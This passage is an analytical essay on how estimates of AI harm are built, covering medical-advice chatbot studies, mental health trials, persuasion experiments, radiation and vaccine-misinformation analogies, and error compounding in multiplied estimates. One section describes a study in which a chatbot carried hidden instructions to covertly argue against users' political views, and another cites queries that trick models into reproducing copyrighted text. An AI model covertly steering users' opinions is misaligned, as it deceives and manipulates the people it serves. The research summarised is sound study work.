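The researchers concluded that millions of patients could be receiving unsafe advice. Their figure of 43 million counts the Americans who ask a chatbot a medical question at least once a month, so the number of questions must be higher. Applying GPT-4o's rate to the 43 million would give 5.8 million. But they deliberately chose questions that asked for advice on diagnosis or treatment, which carry the most risk, so 5% may be too high for health questions in general. Only one physician rated each answer, and a more lenient or stricter panel would have changed the rates.

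The 2 million figure counts unsafe answers, and the study provides no comparison for estimating how much harm the chatbots added. Draelos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often physicians give unsafe answers, though they expect the rate to be far below 5%. But many people who ask a chatbot would not otherwise have asked a physician. Ordinary search results are an obvious alternative comparison, since the researchers took their questions from a search engine's suggestions, but they did not grade those results. If people would have found unsafe advice 4% of the time by searching, the chatbots add 430,000 unsafe answers a month, and if the rate for searching is 6%, they prevent the same number.

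Individual cases can't show which is closer. Draelos and colleagues mention a man with rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, whom ChatGPT reportedly sent to an emergency department. They also mention an elderly man whom it falsely reassured during a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a stroke. They suspect that cases of false reassurance are underreported, since few people search a patient's chat history after a disaster. Cases where a chatbot prevented harm may also go unreported, because the patient never finds out what would have happened.

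### The same models with and without users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues made the kind of comparison that the 2 million figure lacks. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

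When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in less than 44.2%. The control group chose correctly about as often as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

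Much of the models' knowledge did not come up in the conversations. Depending on the model, a relevant condition was mentioned in only 66% to 73% of them. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often left it out of their final answer, perhaps because about two-thirds of the conditions the models suggested were wrong.

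Across all four groups, participants chose the wrong course of action in about 57% of responses. Of 1,000 people in these situations, about 570 would choose wrongly whether or not they consulted a chatbot. If all of them consulted one, a reporter could accurately write that 570 bad decisions followed chatbot advice, but the number due to the chatbot would be close to zero, give or take roughly 50 given the size of the groups. That margin is 5% of the 1,000 people, as large as the unsafe rate from which Draelos and colleagues derived their 2 million figure.

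The experiment also shows that test scores can overstate benefits. People who used the models were worse at naming conditions than people who used a search engine, yet a company could cite the 94.9% to claim that its model would correctly inform nearly everyone who asked. Bean and colleagues also tried exam questions on the same topics and simulated patients played by a language model. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well real people did, and the simulated patients did better than the real people.

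The participants were imagining symptoms, and people in real pain may read the answers more carefully or panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the missing details from users, but a higher score on a medical exam would not show that they are.

### Trials of chatbots and mental health

Researchers know even less about what a bad reply does to someone's mental health. For their August 2026 review, Diel and colleagues collected 119 articles on possible harms. They concluded that it is unclear how often chatbots make things up, flatter users or show bias in mental health conversations, and how much this affects users. Of 29 articles on using chatbots for support, 18 tested chatbots on written cases with no real user. None of the studies quantified the harm from a bad reply. Six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot may reinforce a user's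 delusions, were purely conceptual, and the seventh was a benchmark.

The review excluded articles on benefits by design, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Randomised trials can measure both harms and benefits, and those reported in 2026 found both.

The best evidence of harm from ordinary use comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a trial that randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03) and spent more time with people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, not for company. Some said they had asked other people for help with things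 they would normally have given to a chatbot.

If that is right, AI can make people lonelier without giving any bad answers, and that harm would not show up in any benchmark failure rate. But participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may explain part of the result. The trial also measured what happens when one person gives up AI for two weeks while everyone around them keeps using it. The effect could be larger or smaller if nobody had AI assistants.

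Women in Mexico, by contrast, benefited from an AI app called Mindsurf. Zijtregtop's *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* describes a trial by the economists Manuela Angelucci, Raissa Fabregas and Antonia Vazquez, who worked with the company behind the app. They recruited 1,964 women with at least mild psychological distress and gave a random half free access. Over six months, access improved the women's overall mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations. It reduced the share with moderate or worse depression by 12.6 percentage points and the share with moderate or worse anxiety by 8.7 points. Women with access were also 5 points more likely to use psychotherapy, so the app did not replace professional care.

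Mindsurf also includes a mood diary and audio exercises, so the chatbot may have produced only part of the benefit. Its developers restricted the chatbot to topics from cognitive behavioural therapy, and people review worrying conversations. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone in distress opens a general-purpose chatbot.

Other trials have found benefits of about the same size on average. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a pooled analysis of 39 randomised trials, in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.31 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28, both small effects. Thirty-five of the trials had a high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew whether they were talking to a chatbot, and trials that found no effect on depression seem to have gone unpublished. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*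 reports an earlier analysis of 32 studies, which found an effect on depression of 0.29. Its searches ended in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so older and simpler chatbots apparently helped about as much.

Whether an AI companion worsens loneliness depends on what it is compared with. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student they didn't know, talking to a supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The AI companion therefore had no effect compared with the journal, but a bad effect compared with human contact. To estimate the harm from AI companions, researchers would need to know whether users have given up human contact or something like journaling, and many isolated people may have given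 up neither.

Two further trials had different results on whether chatbots reduce loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days, with no overall difference in loneliness. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used an app called Flourish became less lonely over a semester, though the app had no effect on negative feelings. The control group also became less lonely, but more slowly, so without it the researchers would have credited Flourish with the whole fall in loneliness.

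### Harms too rare for a trial

These trials measured common problems such as loneliness and mild depression, but the most alarming totals concern suicide and psychosis. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 people who don't use a chatbot die by suicide each year and that a chatbot raises the risk by half. Researchers would need to follow about 1.5 million people for a year, half with the chatbot and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A year-long trial the size of the Mexican one would probably record no suicides. A trial can therefore show that a chatbot helps the average user while missing a serious danger to a few. Diel and colleagues add that randomised trials designed to look for harm are often unethical.

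For rare harms, researchers will have to rely on non-randomized comparisons. They could compare the chat histories of people who died by suicide with those of similar people who did not, matched on earlier diagnoses and treatment. They could also use differences in timing. For example, if a company releases a safer model in some countries a month before others, researchers could check whether hospital admissions for self-harm change only in the countries that received it first. Both designs need AI companies to share records with outside researchers, and the first also needs the consent of bereaved families. Without such studies, the relative risk of suicide for chatbot users could be above or below 1, so an estimate of the deaths chatbots cause each year could have the wrong sign.

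## Multiplying a small effect by a large population

When researchers can show that an AI system harms its users, the average effect is often too small for any one person to notice. Estimators then multiply it by hundreds of millions of users. For example, if a chatbot raised each user's chance of an injury by one in 100,000, 800 million users would suffer 8,000 extra injuries.

The total from multiplying a small average effect by a large population could be real, but only if users get roughly the exposure that the researchers tested and the effect lasts long enough to matter. An average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. If loneliness rises by 0.1 points on average, everyone may have become slightly lonelier, or one user in ten may have become a full point lonelier while the others stayed the same.

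### The shape of the dose-response curve

Someone who has results only for a high dose has to guess the dose-response curve at lower doses, as with the animal tests of chemicals. In an invented example, people in a trial use a chatbot for ten hours a week, and it harms 1% of them. Outside the trial, 100 million people use it for an average of six minutes a week. The table shows how many of them it would harm under three different curves.

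| Curve | If everyone uses it for six minutes | If 1 million people use it for ten hours and the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line: risk is proportional to time | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Threshold: no risk below one hour | 0 | 10,000 |
| Vulnerable minority: any use harms 1% of people, and no amount harms the rest | 1 million | 10,000 |

The trial result fits all three curves. Both columns contain the same total hours, but an estimator can ignore how those hours are spread only if the curve is a straight line. The last figure in the table also depends on heavy users being no more vulnerable than anyone else. If all the vulnerable people were heavy users, that figure would be 1 million.

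### Radiation doses too small to study

Specialists in radiation have argued about such sums for decades. Their usual assumption, called linear no-threshold, is that cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. The number of deaths then depends only on the collective dose, which is the average dose multiplied by the number of people. The sievert is a unit of dose that allows for how harmful different kinds of radiation are. If 100 million people each receive 0.01 millisieverts, about as much as they get from natural sources in a day or two, the calculation is:

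0.00001 sieverts × 100 million people = 1,000 person-sieverts

1,000 person-sieverts × 5% per sievert = 50 deaths from cancer

Fifty extra cancer deaths among 100 million people is an added risk of one in 2 million per person. If a fifth of the population would die of cancer anyway, no study could detect 50 deaths on top of those 20 million. Researchers have trouble detecting extra cancers even at 100 millisieverts, 10,000 times the 0.01 millisieverts in this example.

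The International Commission on Radiological Protection is an independent body whose recommendations underlie most national radiation rules. It uses the straight line between dose and risk to set protective limits, but in Publication 103 (2007) it warns against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations, because the calculation hides large biological and statistical uncertainties. The commission intends collective dose to be used for comparing options, such as two ways of protecting workers at a power station. An error in the 5% risk estimate would affect both options alike, so it would usually leave their ranking unchanged.

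One objection is that leaving out the 50 deaths assumes that small doses do nothing. An earlier review, ICRP's *Low-dose Extrapolation of Radiation-related Cancer Risk* (2005), concluded that the evidence did not favour a universal threshold below which radiation causes no cancer. Even if there is a threshold, natural radiation may already have taken people past it. Small sources also add up. If 100 companies each exposed the same population to 0.01 millisieverts, the straight-line estimate would be 5,000 deaths, although each company could dismiss its own 50 as too few to detect.

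Both sides have reasonable arguments, so an estimator should give the risk per person and a range that includes zero, and state that the figure of 50 depends on assuming a straight-line relationship. Anyone who multiplies an average effect of AI by a number of users makes the same assumption, usually with much less evidence about the shape of the curve.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

A good example of multiplying effect by exposure is Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand's 2024 study in Science of COVID-19 vaccine stories on Facebook. They measured how much headlines changed people's intentions and then looked up how many people had seen each story.

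VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the two experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 false or misleading items that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one debunked item lowered intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the second, 10,122 people took part in a similar test of 90 widely shared articles. The only feature that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. After the researchers controlled for that, whether the headline was false made no significant difference.

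The researchers used ratings from other participants and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), these links received 2.7 billion views, but links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation accounted for only 0.3% of the views. One mainstream headline, about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

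CIDRAP's *Study* reports that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per US Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged misinformation, a ratio of about 46. Flagged links had 8.7 million views, and 8.7 million × 1.5% ÷ 233 million users is 0.056%, close to the smaller figure.

The flagged posts did more damage per view, so a test that ranked posts by how badly they misled each reader would have put them at the top. Benchmarks that focus on a model's most outrageous answers could similarly mislead a company about which errors do the most total harm if milder errors reach far more people.

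### From intentions to vaccinations

The study measured what people said they would do. To estimate how many went unvaccinated, the researchers needed another factor:

233 million users × 2.28% = 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated

5.3 million × 60% = about 3 million fewer people vaccinated

In *Misleading headlines in mainstream media are more dangerous than outright fake news* (2024), Allen says the 60% is an assumption taken from other research and calls the result "a rough estimate".

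*Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz et al., 2022) used a similar factor for advertisements encouraging vaccination. In 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram, the advertisements raised the share of favourable survey answers by only 0.55 percentage points. But they reached 2.1 billion people, so the researchers estimated that the advertisements had influenced 11.6 million. Across US counties, survey answers and vaccination rates had a correlation of 0.6. Multiplying the 11.6 million by 0.6 gives about 7 million extra vaccinations.

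The comparison between counties shows that places with more favourable answers also had more vaccinated people, but not that 60% of the people won over by an advertisement went on to get vaccinated. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the factor would be wrong if the effect wore off quickly or if those people faced unusual obstacles. The 0.55-point figure also combines answers to seven questions, including whether people knew how to get a vaccine. The advertisements had no significant average effect on willingness to get one.

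The estimate of 3 million has similar weaknesses. Participants gave their answers soon after seeing a headline, whereas many younger Americans had to wait weeks before they could get a vaccine. Weighting each link by its views also counts the tenth alarming headline that someone sees as heavily as the first. The data left out videos, photos and text posts, so VaccineNation calls the estimate a lower bound. That is correct only if the other assumptions don't inflate the total by more than these omissions reduce it.

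The factor of 46 is more reliable than the 3 million because the number of users and the 60% apply equally to both kinds of content and cancel out. But the factor still relies on predicted effects for thousands of untested headlines.

People who repeat a result can easily report intentions as actions. In *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, Walsh quotes Allen as saying that people who saw the content were "2.3 percentage points less likely to get vaccinated". That figure is the drop in intentions to get vaccinated, averaged over all US Facebook users, including those who saw none of the stories. With the 60% factor, the fall in actual vaccination would be about 1.4 percentage points.

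*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, concluded that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions and that few studies measure behaviour. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) uses the vaccination rates of US counties, so it does not have to convert intentions into behaviour. However, counties where people see more antivaccine tweets may differ in other ways that affect vaccination.

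### Chatbots that argue with paid participants

Most experiments on AI persuasion also measure its effect on people who are already attentive. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), paid participants discussed with a chatbot whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately, but the gain was only about 5 points five weeks later. Using the immediate result for an election a month away would therefore overstate the effect more than twofold. A three-minute video of a teacher was about as persuasive as the chatbot.

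In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid UK adults to talk to chatbots about real petitions for an average of seven minutes, and measured how many signed. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Multiplying the larger figure by the UK's roughly 48 million registered voters gives more than 9 million extra signatures, but this assumes that every voter would agree to have the conversation.

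The study also suggests that changes in opinion are a poor predictor of actions. Across 15 combinations of models and instructions, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). In the second experiment, chatbots that concentrated on facts about the issue had the largest effect on opinions but the smallest effect on signing. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

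Researchers can also use such conversations to rank models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. But a less persuasive model could change more votes if more people discussed politics with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive, and cautioned that people might not be willing to have them outside a paid survey.

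### Getting voters to start a conversation

Chen and colleagues tested that willingness with advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. Even with an offer of $1, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement wrote at least two messages, or about 0.9%. The researchers then calculated what would happen if 130 million American adults, about half the total, saw it. The first two lines below leave out the response rate, and the third includes it:

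130 million × 13% = 17 million votes

130 million × 5% = 6.5 million votes

130 million × 0.88% × 5% = about 57,000 votes

Accounting for the effect fading over time removes more than half of the original total, and accounting for the conversation being voluntary removes 99% of what is left. Even the 57,000 may be too high, because it depends on the chatbot persuading people who respond to an advertisement as well as it persuades survey participants, who seemed more engaged in the transcripts. A "vote" here also means one more person who supports the tuition policy, and that person may not change which candidate they vote for.

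Vote totals rise in proportion to the number of voters persuaded, but the winner changes only when the added votes cross a threshold. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes combined, and losing all three would have produced a tie in the electoral college. If a campaign gained 57,000 votes spread evenly across the country, only about 4,000 would fall in those states. A campaign that could target those states might need far fewer than 57,000 to change the result.

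Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. This ranking depends on how they adjusted survey effects to real-world conditions. They asked 12 experts what share of an advertisement's survey effect would remain outside a survey, and the median answer was 14%. To be conservative, they used the lowest answer, 1%, for the advertisements, but they did not reduce the chatbot's effect. At 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530.

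The chatbot's effect may deserve a smaller discount, since anyone who types replies to it is paying attention. But the comparison still doesn't support the claim that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Millions of people already use popular chatbots, so a company that runs one doesn't need to advertise for conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how far such a company could exploit those conversations. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

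For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject. That conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of hidden argument. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the single conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and the hidden argument shifted them by 1 point.

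Part of the difference arose because basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group with the hidden instructions had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. They had chosen the subject because it would come up relatively often. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations, and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In one week in September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

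Correcting for exposure alone would still give the wrong answer. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Multiplying that by the effect of the open conversation gives:

0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations

This is more than five times the measured effect. A passing mention exposes people to much less of an argument than a whole conversation about the subject. In a typical conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words with the hidden version and 212 with the open one. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings met the argument 2.4 times as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, but the study found no sign that it persuaded them more. This is some evidence against a linear relationship between exposure and persuasion, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

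In an electorate of 150 million, a shift of 21 points would be 31.5 million votes, and a shift of 1 point would be 1.5 million. The 95% interval around the smaller shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 2.4 million votes in the wrong direction to 5.6 million in the intended one. These totals assume that every voter uses the chatbot as much as the participants, whom the researchers paid to have at least ten conversations a week.

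The 1 point isn't an upper limit, because a determined company could train its model to be more persuasive or have it raise politics more often. But users might leave, since even with the restrained instructions in this experiment, participants rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The chatbot argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, so the 1 point also isn't a net gain for either side. If it did the same across a whole electorate, many of the changed votes would cancel out. A company trying to win a referendum would have to push everyone in the same direction, and a rival chatbot pushing the other way could undo much of the effect. An estimate of votes gained should count only the difference between changes in each direction, while an estimate of how many people a chatbot has manipulated should count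 both.

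## How errors grow when uncertain estimates are multiplied

Every input to a harm total is uncertain, and multiplying the inputs also multiplies their errors. The size of the error in the total depends mostly on whether the input errors tend to go in the same direction.

Take an invented chatbot with these figures:

1 billion uses × 0.1% × 10% × 10% × 1% = 100 injuries a year

The percentages are the share of uses in which a dangerous situation arises, the failure rate, the chance that the user acts on the bad answer, and the chance of an injury that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the estimator's 90% range for each of the five inputs runs from a third of the figure to three times it. The failure rate, for example, has a 90% chance of being between 3.3% and 30%, a 5% chance of being lower, and a 5% chance of being higher.

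### Independent errors

If the true value of every input were three times the estimate, there would be 3⁵ = 243 times as many injuries, or 24,300. When the errors are independent, this almost never happens, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. The chance that all five true values are at least three times their estimates is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

Independent errors grow with the square root of the number of inputs. If an estimator knows each of n inputs to within a factor of k, the 90% range for the product is a factor of k^√n either way. For the chatbot, that is:

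3^√5 ≈ 12

The total is therefore probably between 9 and 1,200 injuries. This assumes that each input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. An input is then as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, and the 100 is the median, so the true total is equally likely to be above or below it. When the inputs have different ranges, the factor K for the product comes from:

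(log K)² = (log k₁)² + (log k₂)² + …

Ranges this wide are common. According to *How certain is that environmental risk estimate*, published in Resources, actual environmental risks can be higher or lower than estimated by factors of tens to hundreds or more. The article compares this to knowing only that someone earns between $5,000 and $500,000 a year.

### Errors in the same direction

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) warn in *Judgmental Decomposition* that errors can be "explosive" when they go in the same direction. If two inputs are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. The table shows how the chatbot total changes as the correlation between the errors rises from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always in step).

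| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty in the total, either way | 90% range for injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 12 | 9 to 1,200 |
| 0.2 | factor of 27 | 4 to 2,700 |
| 0.5 | factor of 70 | 1 to 7,000 |
| 1 | factor of 243 | 0.4 to 24,300 |

Errors in the inputs to an estimate of AI harm often share a cause. An automated grader that flags too many harmless conversations can inflate both the share of risky conversations and the failure rate. If a chatbot's users are more isolated than the estimator thinks, they may be in danger more often and also more likely to follow its advice. Someone who finds the technology alarming may choose high values for all five inputs.

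Errors can also offset each other. An estimator who defines an emergency too broadly will count too many emergencies but find fewer injuries per emergency, because many of the cases are mild.

### Compounded caution

People who are afraid of understating a danger often choose a high value for each input. In the chatbot example, the 95th percentile of each input, which the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is three times the median. Using it for all five inputs gives 24,300 injuries. If the errors are independent, the chance that the true total is that high is about 1 in 8,500, and the 95th percentile of the total is only about 1,200.

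Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, accused the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of this kind of exaggeration. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To estimate the highest individual risk, it assumed that someone spent an entire life outdoors at the most polluted spot. Each assumption may look prudent on its own, but if assessors multiply five independent inputs, each set at twice its expected value, they overstate the expected risk by a factor of 32. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two options for each of three inputs and got risk estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

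Such caution can make people less safe, because assessors exaggerate some dangers more than others. Suppose that chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may lead people to use A instead.

Comparing a worst-case total for one risk with a best guess for another can make the wrong risk look larger. This could have happened when the EPA was deciding whether to restrict lead in petrol. Critics argued that removing the lead would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated benzene's risk to the whole population from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times as much, but it counted heart disease deaths from lead only among white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. The agency restricted lead anyway, because even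 the exaggerated benzene risk was small. The same mistake in comparing two AI risks could have a worse outcome.

In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993), Burmaster and Harris made a related complaint about the US programme for cleaning up polluted sites. The EPA had decided that no more than 5% to 10% of potentially exposed people should face a risk above its target. But its instructions combined so many cautious assumptions that clean-ups had to be far stricter than this limit required.

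It is harder to say how much agencies exaggerated in practice. Resources' *Has risk assessment become too conservative* reports that re-evaluations of chemicals such as dioxin and arsenic generally lowered the official risk by about a factor of 10, far less than 35,000. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputed the view in Congress that risk experts are overcautious.

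In public health, a "conservative" estimate is a high one, but campaigners usually use the word for a low estimate that critics can't easily attack. Low values compound in the same way, so setting all five chatbot inputs to their 5th percentile gives an estimate of 0.4 injuries a year.

### Splitting an event into too many stages

Low guesses can also compound when someone divides a single event into steps. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each:

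0.5⁶ = 1.6%, or about 2%

Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that he had "basically" got the race wrong, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. One upset doesn't prove that 2% was too low, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the method was faulty and called it the multiple-stage fallacy.

The probability of each stage has to be conditional on passing the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared. Silver's numbers implied that Trump would then have a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%. Forecasters also forget alternative routes to the same outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention. People are also reluctant to give probabilities as high as 90%, so a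 long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

A sceptic can underestimate AI harm in the same way. If the true chance at each of five steps is 60% and the sceptic puts it at 30%, the product is 0.24% instead of 7.8%, which is 32 times too low. People who reach the later steps may also be more likely to come to harm than the average patient. For example, someone who stays at home on a chatbot's advice may have nobody nearby to overrule it.

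People also make the opposite mistakes. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses the claim that people fail to multiply along a chain of independent events. Ten such steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 35% of the time, lower than many people expect. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how a long list of alternative routes can inflate a probability. Ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 2% chance, give an 18% chance that at least one occurs. Putting each chance at 10% raises the result to 65%.

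### Why decomposition is still useful

Yudkowsky recommends never multiplying stages, which goes too far. The worst example he gives is a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities was already conditional on the earlier steps going well. His first version was flawed because its catch-all categories for "other" failures added up to 75%, but readers could see those categories, and he reduced them in a later version. He also notes that people routinely multiply stages this way to predict how many potential customers will buy something.

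Splitting an estimate into steps also shows where two people disagree. The analyst Joe Carlsmith put the chance of AI systems disempowering humanity by 2070 at about 5%, based on three premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gave the same premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because a catastrophe could happen without all three being true. Only the separate probabilities show that his greatest doubt was whether sufficiently advanced AI would be possible by 2070.

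Decomposition seems to help most with large, unfamiliar quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong asked 280 people to estimate numbers either directly or in parts. For annual US car accidents, the typical direct estimate was wrong by a factor of 93, and the typical estimate from parts by a factor of 1.9. Across six problems with answers in the millions or billions, the median error fell from a factor of about 27 to about 8. (The paper describes a 20-fold improvement, but it subtracted the error ratios instead of dividing them.)

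For smaller numbers, splitting the problem often made the answer worse. When participants estimated annual immigration from Argentina, splitting raised the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47, apparently because they knew no more about the parts than about the total. Splitting a harm total into inputs is therefore worthwhile only if the estimator has better evidence about the inputs than about the total.

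### The median and the mean

The mean is the average of the possible totals, weighted by their probabilities. For the chatbot with independent errors, the mean is about 305 injuries a year, three times the median of 100. The true total could be thousands above the median but at most 100 below it, so the high values pull the mean up. There is a 77% chance that the true total is below the mean.

Each input's mean is only 1.25 times its median, but for the product of all five the ratio is 1.25⁵, or about 3. Multiplying five best guesses, which are usually closer to medians than to means, will therefore understate the expected harm about threefold. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the mean would be about 26,400, above the top of the 90% range.

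A company deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, because it has to allow for rare but expensive outcomes. In an example from Nichols and Zeckhauser, scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The mean is 1.9 in 100,000, which is almost twice the most likely figure but about a fifth of the cautious estimate of 1 in 10,000.

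### Checking a copyright estimate

The difference between the median and the mean matters in Yu and colleagues' estimate of the copyright damages that a platform might owe when users trick GPT-4 Turbo. Rounded to powers of ten, the calculation is:

10^6.5 queries × 10^−2 × 10^−2 × 10^−3 × $10^4.5 ≈ $10,000 a year

Rounding changes the result little because it raises the failure rate from 0.6% to 1% but lowers the chance of litigation from 0.2% to 0.1%. The unrounded result is about $14,000.

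The number of queries comes from a hypothetical platform where 1,000 daily users send ten queries each, and the bill rises in proportion to that number.

The share of queries that try to trick the model comes from WildChat, where 9,845 of 1,039,785 queries (about 1%) matched well-known patterns for doing so. This share is probably too high because it includes tricks unrelated to copyright, but it also omits users who simply ask for the text of a paywalled article. The 0.6% failure rate doesn't cover such plain requests either, because it comes from a test that inserted copyright requests into a fixed set of the tricks.

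The estimated chance of litigation is less reliable. Yu and colleagues divided 3,944 federal copyright suits a year by about 2 million takedown notices, which are requests to remove material from the internet. But a copyright owner who sends a notice has already found the infringement, whereas usually only the user sees a chatbot's reply. The calculation therefore also needs the chance that the owner finds out.

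Most lawsuits don't end in an award, either. The damages data come from *Statutory Damages Under the Copyright Act*, by Brady, Germano and Sprigman, which collected 277 awards that judges or juries made on the merits between January 2009 and May 2020. That is about 24 a year, or 0.6% of the number of suits filed annually. But defendants in the other suits still pay for lawyers and settlements.

The final input, $31,591, is the centre of the logged awards, not the average award. Yu and colleagues took the logarithms of 202 awards, averaged them and converted the result back into dollars. They give $345 and $2.9 million as the values two standard deviations below and above the centre. If the awards are lognormal with that spread, the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is about 2.26, and the average award is:

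$31,591 × e^(2.26² ÷ 2) ≈ $400,000

This is about 13 times higher. Yu and colleagues chose the lower figure to represent typical severity, without the rare catastrophic awards. But their formula requires the expected loss, which has to include those awards. *Factors in Assessing Statutory Damages for Digital Copyright Infringement* (Soocher, 2012) describes one such award, of $6.6 million over song lyrics.

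The $14,000 doesn't describe a typical year either. The other inputs imply 0.44 lawsuits a year, so if suits occur at random, the platform would face none in about 65% of years and its median annual bill would be zero.

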